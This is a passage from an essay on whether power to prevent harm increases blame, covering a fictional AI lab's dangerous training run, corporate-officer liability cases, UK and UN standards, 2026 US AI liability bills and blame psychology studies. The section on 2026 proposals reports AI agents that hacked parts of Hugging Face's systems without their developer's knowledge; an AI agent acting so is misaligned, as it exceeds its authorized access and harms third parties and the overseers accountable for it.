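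Tort law, which lets people claim compensation for wrongs done to them, usually makes a defendant liable for either all of a loss or none of it. Building on his middle position, Kaiserman (2017) argues in *Partial Liability* that a defendant should be liable only to the degree that her wrongdoing contributed to the loss, because tort law exists to correct injustices that one person inflicts on another, not to punish wrongdoers or spread costs. The chief executive might still have to pay more than 10% under this proposal, because if failing to halt the run was part of her wrongdoing, its contribution to the harm counts too.

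The argument for dividing responsibility by causal share is much stronger for compensation than for blame. A victim should not normally receive more than he lost, so when one person pays more, the others owe less. Blame has no fixed total to divide. If a second thief joins a burglary, each may have to repay only half of what they took, but each is still as dishonest as he would have been alone.

Blame and liability to pay can also differ in other ways. Jubb, in *Contribution to Collective Harms and Responsibility*, points out that someone who wrongfully destroys a very expensive art collection may not have to pay for all of it if paying would ruin her. Conversely, a customer who slips and breaks a vase may have to pay although he is not to blame. Jubb would make people pay according to their contribution only where they could have avoided contributing with fairly little sacrifice. On that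 view, an engineer who could not have left his job without hardship has a good objection to paying even 1% of the damages, but a chief executive who could easily have halted the run does not.

An account of responsibility can also set conditions for it without assigning shares. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, hold that a person is morally responsible for an outcome if and only if she chose her conduct autonomously, her conduct was a causal factor in the outcome, and she had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise. For the second condition they use the NESS test, which requires the conduct to be a necessary element of some set of conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. Omissions can pass this test. The chief executive's failure to halt the run and the failures of any two leads form such a set, so all four people can be responsible for the run going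 ahead, whatever their shares of the work.

The test can also yield degrees of contribution. There are three pairs of leads, and so three such sets. The chief executive belongs to all three sets and each lead to two, so the ratio of the chief executive's contribution to each lead's is 3 to 2. This differs from all three ratios above, although the run and the rules are the same.

### Is power already part of the causal share?

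One objection to giving the chief executive extra blame for her power is that her causal share already includes it. Her degree of responsibility is 1, rather than 1/2 like a lead's, because she could have halted the run alone. Adding blame for her power to that figure counts the power twice.

Multiplying each person's degree of responsibility by their halting-power index gives 1 × 1/2 = 1/2 for the chief executive and 1/2 × 1/6 = 1/12 for a lead. This raises the ratio between them from 2 to 6, although nobody has learned anything new about either person.

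If this objection is right, the chief executive deserves more blame than a lead because she contributed more to the run going ahead, and her blame never exceeds her properly measured causal share. The objection correctly rules out adding power to a measure that already depends on it. But input shares don't depend on who could halt the run, so someone who starts from the 10% can account for her power without counting it twice.

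A case from Bernstein seems to support the view that when people fail to act, their ability to help directly affects their causal share of the harm. Two friends on the subway, one a black belt and the other untrained and inept, watch a mugging and do nothing. They could have stopped it together, but neither could have stopped it alone. Bernstein thinks the black belt is intuitively more causally responsible for the mugging because he was more able to help.

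The formulas do not explain the intuition that the black belt was more of a cause. If either friend had stepped in, the mugging would have depended on the other's conduct, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. People may be reasoning in the opposite direction, from the judgement that the black belt behaved worse to the claim that he was more of a cause. Halpern (2014) observes in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* that judgements about what is normal affect which things people call causes. Braham and van Hees discuss a puzzle that extends the dying tomatoes example from blame to causes. If a plant dies because somebody broke a promise to water it, the Queen of England also failed to water it, but hardly anyone would say that she caused its death.

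This weakens the reply that blame never exceeds the causal share. If people judge how much someone caused partly by how badly she behaved, blame and causal share will agree, but only because the share already includes the moral judgement it was supposed to support. Bernstein similarly objects that theories in which human norms determine what causes what can match people's moral intuitions because those intuitions are part of the theory.

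The objection also does not cover the chief executive who ignores a warning before a run that happens to end safely. Since no harm occurred, any blame she deserves must come from something other than her share of a harm.

### Does power only show how little she cared?

Another answer draws on Björnsson and Brülde's account of responsibility as care. If people are to blame to the extent that they cared too little, the chief executive's power raises her blame only because failing to use it shows how little she cared. Ignoring a danger that she could end with one order shows more indifference than an engineer's silence does.

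On this view, neither causal share nor power directly affects how much blame a person deserves. A chief executive who let the run continue out of indifference could deserve far more blame than would be proportionate to her 10% causal share, while one who agonised over the evidence and misjudged it could deserve much less than a callous lead. The view also avoids the problem of luck, since the other leads' attitudes don't change when a colleague refuses without telling them.

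But the view that blame depends on how little a person cares has difficulty with people who never face the choice. Suppose an engineer would also have let the run continue if he had been chief executive. He cares as little as the actual chief executive does, so it seems that he should be as much to blame. Yet only she let the run continue when she could have halted it.

Braham and van Hees usefully distinguish judging a person's character from holding her accountable for her conduct. The engineer may have as bad a character as the chief executive, but he can be blamed only for what he did or failed to do. He is to blame for working on a run he knew was dangerous and for keeping quiet about it, but not for failing to give an order he had no authority to give. How little a person cared may well determine how serious a failure was, but it does not determine which failures she is responsible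 for.

### Is failing to halt a second wrong?

The remaining answer is that the chief executive committed two wrongs by helping to carry out a dangerous run and failing to halt it. She can be blamed for each, so her total blame can be greater than her share of the work alone would justify.

A person can have the power to prevent a harm without having contributed to it. Suppose a laboratory appoints a new chief executive the day before it receives a conclusive warning about a run, and she reads the warning and lets the run continue. She contributed none of the work or other inputs, but it would be absurd to conclude that she deserves no blame. An engineer, by contrast, can help to carry out a run that he has no power to halt.

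Contributing to a harm and failing to prevent it can also differ in seriousness when one person does both. Suppose a run lasts ten weeks and nobody has reason to think it dangerous until a test at the end of week six. The chief executive's work in the first six weeks was innocent, so she deserves no blame for it, however large it was. If she lets the run continue after the test, she deserves blame for that decision, since the last four weeks happened because she did not give an order she knew she should give.

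The leads may also have done something wrong besides their work. Each failed to refuse and, perhaps more seriously, failed to speak to the other two. It is therefore not obvious that the chief executive deserves much more blame than a lead. She had more power but did less of the work, and nobody has a formula for weighing the two. Splitting her blame into a part for her work and a part for her failure to halt does not avoid double counting if the degree of responsibility is used in both parts. If that degree measures the failure to halt, the blame for her work has to rest on the work alone.

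A critic can object that this view counts the same wrong twice. A driver who speeds towards a crossing presses the accelerator and fails to brake, but he doesn't deserve twice the blame. The objection is right about some cases. If the chief executive orders a run that she already knows is dangerous and then doesn't cancel it, the order and the failure to cancel it are parts of the same wrong. Her power still matters because she used it to start the run, but her failure to cancel it adds little to her blame.

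Her failure to stop is most clearly separate when something new requires a new decision, such as a test result that arrives after the work has begun. Even then, counting her failures is a poor way to measure her blame. If she ignores five copies of the same warning, she is probably somewhat more to blame than someone who ignores one, because she had more opportunities to reconsider, but she is not five times as much to blame.

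## How do law and business standards treat the power to prevent harm?

Since the 1940s, American courts have held managers criminally liable for some violations of food and drug law that they had the authority to prevent, even if the managers knew nothing about them. Lawyers call this the responsible corporate officer doctrine, and it is probably the clearest example of a legal rule that bases liability on the power to prevent harm.

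### Two Supreme Court cases

Joseph Dotterweich was president and general manager of the Buffalo Pharmacal Company, which bought drugs from manufacturers and resold them under its own label. Federal prosecutors charged him and the company with shipping adulterated and misbranded drugs across state lines, a misdemeanour under the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938. The prosecutors did not have to prove that he knew anything was wrong with the drugs. The jury could not agree about the company but convicted Dotterweich, and the judge fined him and gave him 60 days' probation. An appeal court overturned the conviction, reasoning that Congress had meant to punish the company.

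In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court restored Dotterweich's conviction by five votes to four. Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that everyone with "a responsible share" in the forbidden transaction commits the offence. He admitted that the burden might fall on a person "otherwise innocent but standing in responsible relation to a public danger". He reasoned that somebody has to bear the risk of bad drugs, and that managers at least have an opportunity to find out about them, while customers are helpless. He declined to define who has a responsible share and left that to prosecutors, trial judges and juries.

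The Court gave a clearer test in *United States v. Park* (1975). John Park ran Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees and 16 warehouses. In 1970, the Food and Drug Administration wrote to him about insanitary conditions in the company's Philadelphia warehouse. In late 1971, its inspectors found rodents in the Baltimore warehouse. When they returned in March 1972, conditions had improved, but rodents were still contaminating some of the food. Acme pleaded guilty. Park went to trial and testified that he had asked the company's vice president for legal affairs about Baltimore and learned that the manager there was already dealing with it. He said he did not see what more he could usefully have done. The jury convicted him on five counts, and the judge fined him $50 on each.

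The Supreme Court upheld the conviction by six votes to three. Under its test, prosecutors must show that the defendant's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation, or to correct it promptly, and that he failed to do so. Officers must look for violations and, above all, set up measures that prevent them. An officer can defend himself by producing evidence that he was powerless to prevent or correct the violation, and prosecutors must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that he had that power. The Court rejected Park's claim that he had relied on his subordinates, partly because the Philadelphia letter had given him reason to doubt that this system was working.

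The test concerns power over the violation, which is closer to the power to halt than to the power to prevent the final harm. Prosecutors did not have to show that Acme's food made anyone ill, and Park could not have defended himself by arguing that a rival's warehouse also had rats. If a similar rule applied to the fictional laboratory, the chief executive could hardly claim to have no power over a forbidden training run. A research lead could say that she needed a second lead to halt the run, but a prosecutor would ask whether she had tried to find one.

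### Does the doctrine punish people who are not at fault?

Justice Frank Murphy, writing for the four dissenters in Dotterweich's case, objected that guilt is personal and that nobody had shown Dotterweich even knew of the shipments. Justice Potter Stewart, who dissented in Park's case, would have accepted a conviction for carelessness but thought the trial judge had let the jury convict Park because of his job.

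The usual argument for holding a corporate officer liable for his company's violation is that he answers for his own failure to prevent it, not for someone else's failure. Chief Justice Warren Burger made this point in *United States v. Park* and added that the duty is demanding but falls on people who chose to take charge of businesses that affect public health. On this view, an officer is responsible for a violation he had the power to prevent and did not, but he has a defence if he could not have prevented it.

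A person can be able to prevent a violation without being at fault for it. Suppose Park had supervised his 16 warehouses so well that each had only a 1% chance of a violation in any year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one violation would still be about 15% in a year (1 − 0.99¹⁶) and about 80% over ten years. He could have prevented each violation by paying for another inspection or closing the warehouse, so he probably could not plead powerlessness, although few people would blame him. The doctrine requires that the officer had a duty and the ability to prevent the violation and failed to do so. It does not require that he knew or should have known of the danger, and it leaves little room for other excuses.

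Small penalties made the responsible corporate officer doctrine easier to accept, but it looks harsher when the penalty is prison. Jack DeCoster and his son Peter ran an Iowa egg producer whose eggs caused a large salmonella outbreak in 2010. Both pleaded guilty as responsible officers, without admitting that they had known the eggs were contaminated, and received three months each. A federal appeal court upheld the sentences in 2016 by two votes to one. The majority stressed that the DeCosters had been negligent, which suggests that judges look for fault when the punishment is serious, even if the conviction does not depend on it.

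### Reasonable steps in British finance

The United Kingdom's rule for senior managers in finance takes fault into account from the start. After the financial crisis of 2008, a parliamentary commission concluded that top bankers had escaped accountability by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. Since 2016, banks have had to set out each senior manager's responsibilities in writing, so that regulators can tell who was in charge of what.

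These managers also have what the law calls a duty of responsibility. A regulator can act against a manager if it shows that:

- the firm broke a regulatory requirement;
- she was responsible at the time for managing the activities in which the breach occurred;
- she did not take the steps that a person in her position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent the breach or stop it continuing.

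Parliament originally planned to presume that a senior manager was responsible unless she could show that she had taken reasonable steps. It dropped this presumption before it took effect, so the regulator has to prove its case. The regulator can fine her or ban her from senior posts, but it cannot send her to prison. A separate criminal offence covers decisions that cause a bank to fail, and it extends to senior managers who could have taken steps to prevent such a decision but did not. It carries up to seven years in prison, but only if the manager was aware of the risk and her conduct fell far below what could reasonably be expected.

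The case of Carlos Abarca shows how regulators judge reasonable steps, although the regulator brought it under a companion conduct rule that uses the same idea. Abarca was chief information officer of TSB, a British bank that moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system in April 2018. The move went badly, and many customers could not use their accounts. TSB had relied on a sister company, SABIS, to build and run the system, and SABIS relied on its own suppliers. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, found that Abarca had not made sure that TSB properly reassessed SABIS's ability to do the work, and that he had accepted SABIS's assurances of readiness without enough checking. In 2023, it fined him £81,620.

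Abarca's authority made him the person to ask, but the fine depended on how he used it. If he had questioned SABIS closely and it had deceived him, he would have had a good defence, even though he could have postponed the move. By the same test, Park would not be liable in the imagined case where his warehouses were well run.

### Leverage and the UN Guiding Principles

Park and Abarca answered for what happened in their own companies. Many companies also have leverage over the conduct of others. In 2005, the political scientist John Ruggie became the UN Secretary-General's special representative on business and human rights. One proposal at the time would have tied a company's responsibilities to its "sphere of influence", requiring it to act on abuses it could influence.

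In a 2008 report, Ruggie rejected the idea that a company is responsible for abuses by anyone over whom it has some leverage, including abuses unrelated to its business. He objected that this idea assumes "can implies ought", which reverses the familiar principle that "ought implies can". He did not want companies to use their influence over governments whenever they had it. He also warned that governments could exploit such a rule by neglecting their own duties. For example, a government might not build clinics in a mining region, in the hope that public pressure would make the mining company build them.

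In 2011, the UN Human Rights Council endorsed the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. Under these principles, which are not legally binding, a company should avoid causing or contributing to abuses and try to prevent abuses that its business relationships link directly to its operations, products or services. Its leverage matters only once it is involved in one of these ways. Under Principle 19, what it should then do depends partly on how it is involved and partly on how much leverage it has.

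Suppose a clothing retailer learns that a supplier locks the fire exits of its factory. If the retailer is a large customer, it should use its leverage, perhaps by threatening to withdraw its orders. If it is a small customer, it should try to gain leverage, for example by joining other buyers to approach the factory. If that fails, it should consider leaving, after asking whether this would make the workers worse off. A lack of leverage therefore doesn't completely excuse a company that is already involved, because the company has to try to gain more.

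In *The Case for Leverage-Based Corporate Human Rights Responsibility* (2012), the legal scholar Stepan Wood argued that a company has a responsibility to use its leverage, even if it did nothing to contribute to a human rights violation, when four conditions hold: it has a morally significant connection to the victim or the violator, it can contribute appreciably to improving the situation, it can do so at an acceptable cost, and the threat to human rights is substantial.

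Wood's view differs from Ruggie's less than it first appears, because both require some connection. Suppose police torture a union organiser from a factory that has no dealings with the mining company, and the company's director meets the interior minister every week. The Guiding Principles do not require her to raise the matter, since nothing links the torture to the mine. Wood could say that the company has a connection to the government responsible, that raising the matter privately would be a small burden, and that it might save the man.

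Wood's conditions answer the complaint that leverage would make companies responsible for everything. They are less effective against governments that neglect their duties on purpose, since a mining company may well be able to afford a badly needed clinic. His view is most convincing when the company can help by speaking, and least convincing when it would have to take over a government's work. The word "connection" also leaves much to judgement. A firm that rents computers to the fictional laboratory is clearly connected to a dangerous run, and would already be expected to use its leverage under Principle 19. It is harder to say whether a firm that only shares a director with the laboratory has a morally significant connection.

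### The 2026 proposals on AI

American lawmakers took up the liability of AI companies after a series of hacks by AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks without a person directing each step. *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Dickinson Wright, recounts how OpenAI's agents compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The main federal law on hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally requires intentional or knowing conduct, which is difficult to prove against a company that did not know what its agents were doing. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) also reports that existing law may give no clear answer on liability.

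Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally. Among other things, the attorney general wants a court to stop the company from developing new models without safeguards that a third party has approved. Altman's power matters to this request whether or not he is to blame for past harms, because such an order works only if it binds people with the authority to carry it out.

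Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. According to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, the bill would set separate rules for those who operate agents and those who develop them. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would forbid systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, and would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has set rules. Its penalties would include up to 20 years in prison. The law firm Crowell & Moring reports in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) that Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill that would punish employees of AI companies for certain acts.

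| Proposal | Who would be liable | For what conduct | With what knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act, operators | Those who run AI agents | Running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss | They knowingly ran the agent |
| AI Agent Accountability Act, developers | Those who build AI agents | Not putting reasonable safeguards in place | They knew, or had reason to know, that the agent could hack |
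| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Any person or entity | Violating or circumventing the bans and the pause, or trying to | Recklessness, by one press account |
| Khanna's planned bill | Employees of AI companies | Deploying unauthorised systems or disabling technical safeguards | Not yet clear |

None of these proposals bases liability on power alone, though Park's case nearly does. The developers' rule in the Hawley–Murphy bill is closest to the British test, because it depends on whether there were reasonable safeguards. The operators' rule is harder to interpret, because software cannot be reckless in the way a person can. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, Hawley explained that users would be liable when they deploy agents recklessly.

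Murphy said the bill would force the heads of big AI companies to develop responsibly "or face prison time", but that does not follow from the rule for developers as MeriTalk reports it. A model's developer is normally a company, which cannot go to prison. To convict the company's chief executive, a prosecutor would have to show that she personally took part in the offence, or persuade a court to apply something like the doctrine in Park's case to hacking law. So whether the bill makes executives liable for their power to prevent harm depends on whether it counts them as developers.

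Power has a clearer role in the Sanders bill, if the press account is right. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, the prison terms could apply to certain decision-makers in companies, and to individuals outside companies, who recklessly violate the law. Company staff without that authority would then not face prison. The sponsors' summary does not mention this limit. In either version, a violation is punishable even if no harm follows, so a chief executive who let a forbidden run continue could not use its safe ending as a defense. Khanna's bill would instead apply to an engineer who switched off a safeguard, even if he had no power to halt anything.

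Neither of the announced bills has become law. Sanders's office announced his bill on 3 September in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, and the sponsors introduced it in both chambers later that month. Tom's Guide reports that it is still in committee. Unpassed bills will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, with 56 of the 100 Senate seats according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and President Trump, who has repeatedly rejected new restrictions on AI, can veto whatever passes. Hawley's support gives his bill an advantage with Republicans over the Sanders bill.

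Some commentators argue that AI executives should be personally liable. Baker (2026), in *Like drunk drivers, AI CEOs should be criminally liable*, argues that AI companies are failing to control a product they know is dangerous, and that the people who manage them should be prosecuted under existing laws. Tsetis (2026), the author of *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, co-founded a company that sells hair-growth supplements and invests in Anthropic and xAI. He would hold leaders liable if they release systems they know pose serious risks, underfund their safety teams, ignore those teams' warnings or hide problems from regulators, but not for every failure. This rule is narrower than the one in Park's case, although he supports it by describing how personal liability made him more careful in the supplement business.

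### Would liability make executives avoid power or knowledge?

A law that punishes executives only for what they know gives them a reason to know less. Suppose the fictional laboratory's chief executive can order a free test before a run. The run has a one-in-ten chance of being dangerous, and the test would always reveal the danger. Halting the run would cost her a $2 million bonus. A dangerous run that continues causes harm half the time, and she considers the penalty for that as bad as losing $10 million. She cares only about her own losses.

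| Rule | Expected cost to her of testing | Expected cost to her of not testing |
|---|---|---|
| She is liable only if she knew of the danger | 0.1 × $2m = $200,000 | 0 |
| She is liable if she had the authority to prevent it | 0.1 × $2m = $200,000 | 0.1 × 0.5 × $10m = $500,000 |

If the test reveals a danger, she halts the run under either rule, because continuing would cost her an expected $5 million. But she orders the test only under the rule based on authority, since under the rule based on knowledge she does better by never testing. Even under the rule based on authority, she would do better not to test if the penalty were enforced less than 40% of the time after a harm, because the expected cost of not testing would then fall below $200,000.

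Holding people responsible for what they had reason to know, as well as what they knew, removes much of the incentive to stay ignorant. When Hawley previewed his legislation, he spoke of companies that know their agents are capable of crimes, but the bill as announced also covers developers who had reason to know. After the attack on Hugging Face, a developer of capable agents would struggle to claim it had no reason to suspect they could hack. This standard is less useful for unfamiliar dangers, because a company may have no particular reason to run a test that nobody in the industry runs.

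Tsetis claims that personal liability improved the information he received, because he made sure he heard about problems early, before people could play them down. This is one founder's recollection, but it fits the calculation, since he says the law in his industry held those in charge personally responsible for the safety of their products. In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, most of the firms surveyed said the British regime had improved individuals' behaviour, though firms have a reason to tell their regulator that its rules work.

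A rule based on authority creates a different temptation, to divide the authority among several people. Suppose the chief executive hands decisions about runs to a committee of five, in which three votes are needed to halt, and all five vote to continue a dangerous run. One member's vote would have been decisive only if two others had voted to halt, so each member has a degree of responsibility of 1/3 on Chockler and Halpern's measure, whereas the chief executive deciding alone would have had 1. Each member can truthfully say that she could not have halted the run by herself.

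British banks have less room to do this, because the written statements assign each area to a named person, who has to take reasonable steps even if a committee makes the decisions. In the laboratory's case, the law could also treat creating a committee that cannot act in time as a failure in itself. But companies can shed liability without giving up any power. Dickinson Wright reports that one large AI provider's new commercial terms make business customers "solely responsible" for mistakes its AI makes. The provider can still change or withdraw the model, which its customers cannot do.

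Another approach is to require companies to be able to stop their systems. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, which Crowell & Moring expects him to push for in the new Congress, would require certain companies to keep a technical ability to shut down their AI systems. Those companies could then no longer defend themselves by saying they had built something nobody could turn off. They would still have to decide which of their staff may order a shutdown.

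Liability may also discourage careful people from taking powerful jobs. Burger's answer in Park's case was that nobody has to run a food company. This explains why the burden is fair to those who accept it, but not whether it benefits the public. If cautious candidates decline a post because they could go to prison for a mistake they could not reasonably have avoided, a more reckless person may take it. This is a good reason to prefer the British test when the penalties are severe, because a careful manager can expect to pass it.

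## How do people assign blame to those with more power?

Justice Stewart's worry in Park's case, that jurors might convict a man for the job he held, is plausible. In decades of studies using stories about wrongdoing in organisations, people have usually assigned more blame to whoever held the higher post. The reason is harder to establish, because high and low posts differ in several ways at once.

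### The path model of blame

Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014), in *A Theory of Blame*, distinguish blame from anger and from the judgement that an act was wrong, partly on the ground that blame requires warrant. Their path model describes the grounds that observers look for, and the order in which they look. An observer notices an event that violates a norm, then considers whether a person caused it and whether she did so intentionally. After that, the path divides:

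- If he thinks she acted intentionally, he considers her reasons. He blames her very little if they justify what she did and a great deal if they do not.
- If he thinks she acted unintentionally, he considers whether she should have prevented the event (obligation) and then whether she could have prevented it (capacity).

Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2012) called an earlier version a step model because each judgement builds on the ones before it. The order matters when people judge someone who has power but no duty. Someone who thinks Paul had no obligation to water his neighbour's tomatoes need not consider whether his hose would have reached them. On this model, capacity does not produce blame by itself, but lacking it can excuse a person who had an obligation.

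The steps resemble the conditions for blame that philosophers defend, but Malle and colleagues are describing how observers assign blame, and observers don't always follow the steps. Niemi and Young (2014), in *Blaming the Victim in the Case of Rape*, suggest that some cases may be exceptions to standard models of blame. A man who blames a rape victim for walking home alone is pointing to something she could have done differently, but she had no obligation to do so, and someone else committed the crime.

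Higher rank could increase blame in four ways. Observers might think that a senior person did more to cause the harm, was more likely to have meant it, had a stronger duty to prevent it, or was better able to prevent it. Only the last of these judgements rests directly on her power. Evidence that people blame managers more than staff therefore does not establish that they blame people according to their power to prevent harm.

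### Rank in three cities

After an oil spill, people might blame the pilot who was at the wheel when the tanker hit the reef, or the managers whose decisions or failures to act led to the accident. Zemba uses this example and notes earlier findings that people tend to blame whoever was closest to the harm. This tendency can therefore offset the effect of rank on blame.

For *Corporate Crime through Citizens' Eyes*, Hamilton and Sanders worked with Japanese and Russian colleagues in 1993 to survey random samples of 602 people in Washington, 600 in Tokyo and 597 in Moscow. Response rates were between 64% and 70%. Each respondent heard four stories. In one, a man at a fertiliser factory is under pressure to cut costs, and his decisions lead to a toxic spill. The others are about a car with a dangerous defect, a drug that blinds some of its users, and a newspaper that suppresses a report about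 toxic waste.

The researchers varied the main character's state of mind, whether he held a low or high position, and whether he decided alone, went along with a group or followed orders. This produced 12 versions of each story (2 × 2 × 3). A companion article, *Distributing Responsibility for Wrongdoing Inside Corporate Hierarchies* (1996), gives the average responsibility respondents assigned to the man at the factory, on a scale from 0 to 100.

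| What varied in the factory story | Average responsibility |
|---|---|
| Low post | 77 |
| High post | 86 |
| Followed orders | 74 |
| Went along with the group | 80 |
| Decided alone | 89 |
| Less culpable state of mind | 78 |
| More culpable state of mind | 85 |

Holding a high post added 9 points to the man's average score, and deciding alone rather than following orders added 15. Both results fit the idea that people with more freedom to act differently bear more responsibility. But respondents who heard that he had followed orders still gave him a high average score of 74.

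One weakness of the comparison between posts is that the character with the higher post also did something slightly different. The foreman spills the waste himself, while the manager causes the spill through orders to others. Likewise, the design engineer fails to test the car enough, while the head of the design team fails to order enough tests. Respondents may have been reacting to the manager's use of authority or his involvement of other people, rather than to what he could have prevented. They were also rating "responsibility", which some may have taken to mean the duties of a manager's job more than blame.

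Respondents also rated other people in the company, and Hamilton and Sanders report that when some were held more responsible, others were held less so. The scale did not require this, since a respondent could hold everyone fully responsible. The pattern may arise because the same fact often counts against one person and in favour of another. If a boss gave the order, for example, that adds to his blame and partly excuses the man who obeyed. This explanation is simpler than supposing that people treat blame as a fixed amount to share out.

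### Equal causes, unequal blame

People may blame bosses more only because bosses usually make the decisions and so seem to cause more. *A new look at the attribution of moral responsibility* (Willemsen, Newen and Kaspar, 2018) tested this explanation on 209 people recruited online. In the story, a manager and a technician discuss a spare part that is cheaper and lasts longer but increases the company's emissions. One proposes the part, the other decides to install it, and both say they do not care about harming the environment. For some participants the manager makes the decision, and for others the technician does. In further versions, the part reduces emissions. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far each character had caused the outcome and how much blame or praise each deserved.

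When the manager decided on the harmful part, participants thought he had caused more of the harm than the technician, and they blamed him more. When the technician decided, their causal ratings of the two men no longer differed significantly, yet they still blamed the manager much more. Across all the versions, who had decided made almost no difference to ratings of blame and praise. Partial eta squared, the proportion of the variance in ratings that an effect explains once the other effects have been set aside, was 0.005 for who decided. It was 0.22, which is large by the usual conventions, for the combination of a person's post with whether the outcome was good or bad.

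So participants' blame seems to have gone beyond the causal share they assigned, although a difference that is not significant may still exist. Greater indifference on the manager's part cannot explain the result either, because both characters expressed the same indifference, though participants may have thought it was worse in a manager.

The manager still had power when the technician made the decision. He had proposed the part himself, and like the chief executive who signs away her authority over training runs, he left the decision to someone else, a subordinate he could presumably have overruled. Willemsen and colleagues suggest that participants may have still seen the manager as a cause because he could have stepped in, whereas a technician cannot normally stop a manager's decision. If they are right, power also affected participants' causal ratings, so the ratings do not measure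 causal contribution independently of power.

The direction of influence between judgments of cause and blame is also uncertain. Participants who thought a character had done more to cause the harm also tended to blame him more, with a correlation of 0.61 for the manager and 0.73 for the technician. This is compatible with the path model, in which people judge cause first and then blame. In *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, Spellman argues in reply to that model that influence may run in both directions, with people's thoughts about what might have happened also playing a part.

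Willemsen and colleagues define a social role by what its holder may or must do, the holder's authority over others, and the moral expectations people attach to the role. Their experiment could not separate these features because the manager had more power than the technician and people also expected more of him.

Willemsen and Newen (2025), in *With great(er) power comes great(er) responsibility*, studied people in China, Germany, Poland, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. In all five countries, people assigned more blame to the person higher in a hierarchy and considered that person more of a cause. The size of the difference depended on how each culture thinks about hierarchy.

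### More blame, but not more credit

If people assigned responsibility only according to how much someone could affect an outcome, leaders would receive more of the credit for successes as well as more of the blame for failures. Gibson and Schroeder (2003), in *Who Ought to Be Blamed?*, found that leaders received more blame than people in lower posts, but not more credit. People in lower posts received more credit than blame. Similarly, when the spare part reduced emissions, participants in Willemsen and colleagues' experiment praised the technician more than the manager.

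Willemsen and colleagues attribute the difference to people's expectations. A manager's decisions can affect the public, so people expect him to choose a part that benefits everyone if it costs the company little. He gets little praise for doing so and a lot of blame for doing the opposite. People expect less of a technician, so he gets praise for doing more than his job requires. This explanation relies on obligation, which comes before capacity in the path model, and supports the duty reading of "greater power, greater responsibility".

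Gibson and Schroeder also found that people blame groups less than individuals, and assign less blame and credit to members of organisations with many layers of management than to members of flat ones. A company that moves a dangerous decision from its chief executive to a committee may therefore reduce public anger as well as legal liability. But less anger would be a poor reason to think the committee's members less blameworthy, since people could be less angry simply because they can't connect the decision to a particular person.

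### Presumed motives

Rank can also affect blame through what people assume about the powerful. *The higher they are, the harder they fall* (Fragale, Rosen and colleagues, 2009) reports two studies that varied a wrongdoer's status but kept the act identical. Observers thought the high-status wrongdoer had acted more intentionally and recommended harsher punishment. The difference came from their beliefs about the wrongdoer's motives.

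On the path model, an observer who decides that an act was intentional then considers the person's reasons and may never consider her capacity to prevent the harm. Suppose the chief executive of the fictional laboratory honestly misreads a test result. An observer who assumes that she ignored it to protect her bonus will blame her for a choice she never made. Her position can be some evidence of what she knew, because chief executives usually see more reports than engineers do, but it is much weaker evidence of greed.

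Status differs from power. A famous surgeon may have no authority over the hospital's budget, while an obscure administrator controls it. Research on status has produced conflicting results. Kakkar, Sivanathan and Gobel (2020), in *Fall from grace*, note that some scholars expect people to punish high-status offenders severely when the offence is ambiguous, while others expect the opposite. They propose that the answer may depend on whether the status rests on dominance, gained by making others afraid, or on prestige, gained by being admired.

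A powerful person's promises may also affect how much people blame them. In the first of two experiments in *Strategic Exploitation by Higher-Status People Incurs Harsher Third-Party Punishment*, observers punished high-status people, but not low-status people, more harshly for breaking a norm of cooperation after publicly endorsing it. By analogy, the public might blame a chief executive more than an engineer for signing a safety pledge and then breaking it. One could defend this reaction because more people rely on a chief executive's word, but that defence is based on her promise, not her power to halt a run.

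### Experts on the responsibility of AI developers

The most relevant evidence about AI concerns companies rather than the people in them. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts from 37 countries using a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the others'. Of these, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025. The experts rated how responsible seven types of actor were for addressing each of 24 risks, from false information to weapons, on a scale from 1 ("not at all responsible") to 5 ("primarily responsible").

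Developers of general-purpose AI, such as large language models, received a median rating of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk, as did governments, regulators and standards bodies. Members of the public affected by AI systems received 2 or 3 for most risks, although the experts considered them among the most vulnerable. One expert explained that they "lack both the agency and systemic leverage to mitigate risk". Another gave developers the highest rating because they decide how a model is designed.

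These comments sound like the capacity principle, and the high ratings for governments suggest that the experts were not simply counting contributions to the harm, since AI companies, not regulators, build most of the models. But the study cannot show that capacity is a ground of responsibility, because its definition of responsibility already included it. Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a combination of three things:

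- obligation, or how far the actor should lead efforts to address the risk;
- capability, or whether it has the specialised skills and resources to do so;
- causal influence, or how far it causes or contributes to the harm.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the experts gave one combined rating for who could act, who should act and whose action would be decisive. They also think the experts' disagreements about responsibility are largely normative, so more data would not resolve them.

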